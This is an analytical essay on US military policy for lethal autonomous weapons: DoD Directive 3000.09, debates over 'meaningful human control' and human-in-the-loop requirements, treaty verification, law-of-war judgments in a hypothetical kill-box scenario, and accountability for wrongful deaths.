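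Most of the initiative's material stresses speed, which is a different reason for autonomy from jamming. The argument about speed works best for defence against missiles. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, gave the example of the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, an automatic gun that can shoot down cruise missiles faster than a sailor could respond. Ford (2020) pointed out in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that the gun has been in service for decades without much public alarm. A person switches on its automatic mode, and only where objects in the air are probably hostile. It doesn't follow that an infantry unit in a town needs weapons that fire without approval, since the unit usually has more than a few seconds to decide and has many more civilians around it.

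### Bailey's treaty, and how anyone would check it

In response to the race, Bailey proposed a global agreement on the proper use of AI in war, modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he thought AI was much harder to intercept. Nobody can buy yellowcake uranium on the street, he said, whereas anyone with enough money can rent computing power online and train a model from almost anywhere. He suggested that governments might control certain graphics chips used to train AI, or data centres above a certain size.

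Such controls would suit very large models better than weapons. Software that lets a drone recognise a tank can be small enough to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, and training it doesn't require a giant data centre. Bailey said he didn't know what the best approach was, and he doubted that countries would reach a treaty, because of the "perverse incentive" of global competition.

Ford thought a ban would fail even if countries signed it. Whether a weapon needs a human's approval can depend entirely on its software, so inspectors would have to read the source code of every country's most advanced weapons. Few governments would hand that over. One that did could withhold part of the code, or change it as soon as the inspectors had approved it. It could even keep the code that requests permission to fire, but have another computer respond instead of a person.

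He thought a ban without inspections would bind only governments that keep their word, so democracies might disarm while China and Russia did not. He noted that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons although both belonged to a treaty with inspectors and an organisation to enforce it. He preferred legal reviews of each new weapon and continued talks among government experts at the UN.

This is a strong objection to relying on Bailey's treaty to stop a determined cheat, but it is less convincing against treaties in general, because they can also slow the spread of weapons to countries that do not much want them and give allies a common rule. Ford also had an argument that did not depend on cheating. He thought lethal autonomy could be defensible where there are hardly any civilians, as in a desert tank battle or a fight between underwater vehicles, and he would presumably have thought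 so even if Russia and China had no such weapons.

### If the enemy had overmatch

One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the United States would make different decisions if adversaries fielded fully autonomous lethal weapons and one of them gained "definitive overmatch", meaning clear military superiority. He then immediately asked whether any groups were working on treaties. Bailey answered only the second question. He named CSET and said he hoped policymakers would listen.

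Bailey's moral argument suggests that the Army shouldn't delegate killing to machines even if its rivals do, though he didn't say so. If a machine that decides to kill fails to respect the person it kills, an enemy's use of such machines doesn't change that. But a country that refused to use them and lost a war might see many of its own people killed by them. Bailey would have to accept that outcome to oppose delegation in every case, and nothing he said on the podcast shows that he would.

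History shows that a country doesn't have to copy a weapon just because a rival has it. As Ford noted, the United States still considers itself bound by the ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system. It kept to the ban even though the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. It also finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, years after Syria had used them. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had other ways to deter a biological or chemical attack, and because autonomous weapons may be more useful in ordinary combat. But it still means that people who want to copy a rival's weapon have to show that nothing else would do, not just that the rival has it.

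The Army might sometimes be able to counter rivals' autonomous weapons without using its own. At the 2017 conference General David Perkins, then TRADOC's commander, described how the Army could hide a radio transmitter among hundreds or thousands of identical signals, so that the enemy would waste time and resources working out which was real. Such decoys should work particularly well against a weapon that recognises targets by their signals or shapes and has no human to check uncertain targets. The Army can also jam drones or shoot them down. It would need to understand autonomous weapons to do this well, so the threat from rivals is a better argument for studying and testing them than for using them.

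Lieutenant General Eric Wesley, a senior officer at Army Futures Command, seemed to have something like this in mind in 2019 when he asked whether the Army wanted to "wrestle with the problem now" or let its peers bring AI to the battlefield (quoted in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots*, 2019). But he was talking about AI in general, and the Army could wrestle with the problem and still decide that a machine should not make the final choice.

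The Army has begun to consider the overmatch question for computer networks, where mistakes don't kill anyone directly. After a wargame with technology executives, set in 2027, officials considered a "risk continuum" for deciding when AI agents defending a network could act with less supervision. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime, Breaking Defense reported. An agent might mistakenly shut down a healthy server, but engineers can restart it. With lethal weapons, the Army would have to decide how large an enemy's advantage must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before accepting irreversible mistakes.

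## Whether the Pentagon's rules secure human control and accountability

In 2019 the Mad Scientist staff listed some of the ethical questions that the Army would have to face before it accepted machines' mistakes. In the final report of that year's Austin conference, they asked:

- when it becomes more ethical to let a machine make a decision that may save soldiers' or civilians' lives;
- who is at fault when an autonomous system kills;
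- whether autonomy will be more acceptable in defence, such as shooting down missiles, than in airstrikes and other attacks;
- whether AI can make decisions in line with the Army's core values.

The staff did not attribute these questions to any speaker, and left them open. They published the passage on the Mad Scientist Laboratory, and an investment blog reprinted part of it as *Stuff the U.S. Military is Thinking About* (2019).

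### What the directive answers

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to answering the question about defence. It exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review, but a weapon that picks its own targets for an airstrike must pass it. The exemption covers only weapons that attack equipment, so a defensive gun that shoots people must also pass the review.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, an Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) suggests that militaries accept defensive autonomy because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond and because people believe an operator is overseeing the machine. He doubts that operators provide much oversight, since they tend to trust the machine and have hardly any time to intervene. Defensive systems have also killed friendly troops and civilians in several well-known incidents. So militaries accept these weapons mostly because they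 need them, and he expects people to make the same argument for offensive weapons as combat gets faster.

The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, and the Pentagon's AI principles hold its personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI. Neither rule explains how to divide the blame among the people involved after a wrongful death.

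The directive doesn't establish when a machine's decision is more ethical than a soldier's and, unlike Arkin, doesn't compare the two. The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it explains in the directive's glossary that this doesn't mean getting the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The directive sets no figure for acceptable risk.

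The Pentagon's policy also does not mention the Army's values, which are loyalty, duty, respect, selfless service, honor, integrity and personal courage. The Pentagon's AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) are mostly instructions to the people who build and use the technology. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, doubts that a machine could have such values. He imagines an autonomous Reaper drone that follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded city, waits until they turn into a quieter street, then kills them and several civilians. The strike may be lawful, but one block later the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians, and a human might have chosen to wait.

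The example shows that a machine can obey the law and still fall short of what the Army hopes for in a soldier, even though engineers could presumably program the drone to wait too and many humans would have fired.

### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

People who work on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons disagree about what it requires. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it doesn't require a human in the loop. He says his office left those words out on purpose. But Annett and Giordano (2026), who both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, wrote in *Losing the Loop* that the directive "mandates human involvement in all operational engagement(s)" of AI-based systems.

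The text supports Horowitz. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator once it is switched on, and operator-supervised weapons are only one kind. Supervision is a condition of some exemptions from the senior review, not a general requirement. The Department of Defense does require every design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

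Somebody still has to authorise the weapon's use, but the directive doesn't require anyone to approve or watch each attack. Annett and Giordano are right if, by human involvement, they mean only that authorisation. The term "AI-based systems" is also too broad, because the directive covers only weapons, and not all of them.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile fired where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile. The missile then uses its own recognition software to find a target, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks the two human decisions before launch are enough.

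That is a reasonable reading, but the directive never defines "appropriate". Deveraux found the word nearly two dozen times in a short document and complained that a commander can't tell from it what to do. An official who wanted stricter or looser rules could reinterpret the word without amending the directive.

The Pentagon's rules therefore only partly support Sadowski's 2017 assurance that humans would stay in charge of any decision to kill. The assurance holds if that decision means a commander's order to launch, but neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the rules guarantees that a person will choose each human target.

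DiNapoli quotes two other officials who have made similar statements. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Horowitz's explanation is that senior leaders in such a large organisation sometimes say things that aren't policy.

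### Bailey's gun

On The Convergence, Bailey described a gun pointed at a "kill box", an area where a commander has ordered that anything inside be shot. He called the gun automated because it responds to whatever is there, much as his coffee maker follows its program and starts brewing at six. An autonomous machine has a range of possible behaviours and makes its own decisions, so it is less predictable.

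The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how predictable they are. Bailey's commander has selected an area, and "anything that enters" it is not a specific target group, so the gun can't count as semi-autonomous. If the gun detects each arrival and aims at it, it is selecting targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Since it shoots people, it also needs the senior review.

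The directive doesn't cover mines, which the gun resembles, but this exclusion probably doesn't help Bailey's commander because a gun isn't a mine in the ordinary sense. T. X. Hammes, a writer on future warfare whom Deveraux cites, regards mines as essentially autonomous because they kill people without another human making that decision.

Bailey and the Pentagon would also disagree about the opposite case, a missile that uses an opaque neural network to home in on a tank chosen by an operator. The missile is semi-autonomous under the directive, but Bailey would worry about its unpredictability.

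Whether the gun allows for appropriate human judgment depends largely on where the box is. In a 2018 working paper for UN talks, the United States compared an autonomous system confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire at the same area. A box around such a complex could probably meet the directive's standard, but one around a road junction in a town would be much harder to justify.

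### Meaningful human control

Many advocates of regulation want "meaningful human control" instead, although governments have never agreed on what it means. DiNapoli compares four organisations' definitions and then proposes his own. If the commander switches on Bailey's gun and leaves it unattended, with no way to stop it, they lead to different results:

| Proposal | Main requirements | The unattended gun |
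|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control (2014) | Full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, a quick way to stop the attack | Fails |
| CNAS (2015) | Informed decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, testing and training | Could pass |
| Article 36, a campaign group (2016) | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgement and possible intervention, accountability | Fails |
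| International Committee of the Red Cross (2017) | Predictability, supervision, ability to intervene, limits on targets, place and time, an informed operator | Fails |
| DiNapoli (2026) | A human can understand and shape the system's outcomes | Could pass |

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of loops. He argues that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it, and that a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is in the loop without controlling anything. He wants the Pentagon to ask instead how well people control the whole system, from design and testing to operation and supervision. Less control at one stage would require more at another. He compares this to a father who has taught his own daughter to stop at the road but may need to hold the hand of a neighbour's child.

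His standard would also apply to software that the directive does not cover. At an Army demonstration in 2020, one system compiled data from sensors, another turned it into target coordinates, and a third matched weapons to the targets. Michael Meier, an Army law-of-war adviser, pointed out that the directive governed none of these systems because they were not weapon systems. This gap is serious because a commander may approve every strike and still depend on a machine for the list of targets.

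DiNapoli also has a moral reason, similar to Bailey's. He thinks there must be humans on one side of a war to recognise the humanity of those on the other. He adds that control already has wide support abroad, so the United States could help define the phrase by adopting it.

The US government has consistently resisted the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Horowitz, it objects that the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't have, let alone unguided ones. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the key issue was whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. DiNapoli replies that control is how people get machines to do that, and that the government has sometimes treated "control" as if it meant operating the weapon by hand.

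He is probably right that the two sides are closer than they sound. But he narrows the difference by dropping the ability to intervene, which three of the four earlier definitions require. If the Pentagon adopted his version, it would use the campaigners' phrase without requiring that someone be able to stop an attack, which is what some of them mean by it. The main practical gain would be a rule for software that finds targets.

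### If a civilian enters the box

Suppose the commander expects only enemy soldiers to cross the box, and a farmer walks into it. The gun fires at anything that enters, so it shoots him.

The principle of distinction still applies inside the box, because drawing a box on a map doesn't make everyone in it a combatant. If he knew that farmers used the path, or could easily have checked and didn't, the order to shoot everything was unlawful from the start. If he had good reason to think the area was empty of civilians, the death may be an accident and not a violation. Even then, he must take feasible precautions while the gun is running and stop it if he learns that the farmer is there, which is hardly possible unless someone is watching and the gun can be switched off.

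Proportionality matters when an attack on a lawful target would also endanger a civilian. If six enemy soldiers cross the box while the farmer is close by, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to the farmer against the military advantage of hitting the soldiers. If the farmer is alone, shooting him brings no military advantage to weigh against his life, so proportionality can't justify it.

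The gun makes neither judgement, so its commander has to make both in advance about everyone who might appear while it is on, and his guesses are likely to get worse as the hours pass. He must also consider enemy soldiers who arrive wounded or come to surrender, since the law protects them too.

A gun that recognised civilians and held its fire would, if it worked, be much better for the farmer and easier to use lawfully. But it would also decide who should be a target, which is what Bailey objects to. Under his distinction, the gun that kills the farmer is therefore more acceptable than the one that spares him. Bailey could answer that neither gun belongs on a path that farmers use. That is a good answer for this path, but it doesn't help in a war where soldiers and civilians share most of the roads. In such a war, it is hard to avoid the staff's 2019 question about when a machine's decision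 is more ethical.

### Who is to blame?

With the simple gun, the commander is the obvious person to blame because he gave the order to shoot everything. It is harder to blame anyone if the gun has recognition software that classifies the farmer's hoe as a rifle. The commander relied on a weapon that had passed its reviews, the operator switched it on as he was trained to, and the maker delivered what the contract required. The maker's engineers wrote no rule about hoes, because the network learned from examples.

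Each of them may have behaved reasonably. A criminal court normally looks for intent, recklessness or negligence, and it might not find enough of these in any one person. This problem is called an accountability gap. Human Rights Watch included accountability among the concerns it thought the directive failed to address. Annett and Giordano also warn that as machines become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who is answerable for the outcome.

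DiNapoli is more optimistic. He imagines a commander who sends a drone after a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If there were many blue hats in the area, or the real target wasn't wearing one, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly to blame. If the drone confused yellow with blue, the designers and testers may be to blame. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible.

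This is a useful way to find where the mistake happened, though DiNapoli concedes that it may be hard in practice and needs good records. It doesn't show that the person who made the mistake deserves punishment, because a tester can run every sensible test and still miss the one combination of light and fabric that makes yellow look blue.

Blame can also land on the wrong person. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites a news report that nobody who developed or deployed the system had faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine a "moral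 crumple zone", and the soldier who switches on the gun could easily become one.

### Deveraux's proposal

Deveraux thinks the Pentagon has explained how to develop autonomous weapons but has said little about how to use them. He proposes rules under four headings.

The first is certification, which would require planners and operators to earn a formal qualification and put one organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery centre, in charge of training and doctrine. The second is authority, with policy stating which level of command may release each weapon. A division might control weapons that go deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could use less controversial ones.

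Restrictions would include general limits on targets and a checklist for each mission, covering where the weapon may attack, what it may attack and how long it may run without human contact. For accountability, he wants units to investigate every unintended attack with technical experts and share the findings, possibly in a database like the military's database of aviation accidents.

Under these rules, Bailey's commander would need a certified operator and explicit permission to use the gun. He might have to use it for only a few hours and only against tracked vehicles, in which case the farmer could walk through the box unharmed. Deveraux himself describes a similar scenario, an "aerial minefield" of drones that circle over a set area, attack only armoured or tracked vehicles, and can be switched off when friendly or neutral traffic needs to pass.

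The restrictions are the best part of the proposal because they protect people before anything goes wrong. The accountability rules are better at preventing repeat accidents than at assigning blame. Deveraux would judge commanders and operators case by case, as the Army does after artillery accidents, but he says little about the maker's liability.

His view of human control is less convincing. He argues that humans always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. By that definition no weapon could ever escape human control, so his claim leaves open whether a person will be watching the box. He also wants policy to confirm that lawful planning by a certified staff counts as appropriate human judgment. Commanders would welcome the clarity, but a tired staff can complete a checklist without thinking much about the farmer.

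### The new command and the argument over definitions

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems, will probably put these rules under more strain. Its commander will have good reason to want more autonomous weapons soon, and each new type that falls outside the exemptions needs two rounds of senior review. The Pentagon could hire more reviewers, grant more waivers, or change the rules so that fewer weapons need review. The command could also help by taking charge of the training and doctrine that Deveraux thinks are missing. He allowed for a new agency to take over that job if the Pentagon created a suitable one.

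Faster fielding may not require looser rules. Horowitz wants the military to adopt autonomous weapons more quickly because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Yet he thinks the directive places no undue burden on the services, and that the delays come from officials who wrongly believe it bans such weapons or requires a human in the loop. Explaining the existing policy better would be an easier remedy than rewriting it. The July 2026 Just Security article also opposed overhauling the definitions.

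President Trump has nevertheless ordered an updated directive. If a small change in wording let an operator "select" a target group by drawing a box on a map, Bailey's gun would become semi-autonomous and would no longer need the senior review, even though the farmer would be in just as much danger. The gun would still need a legal review, and the law of war would still bind its commander.
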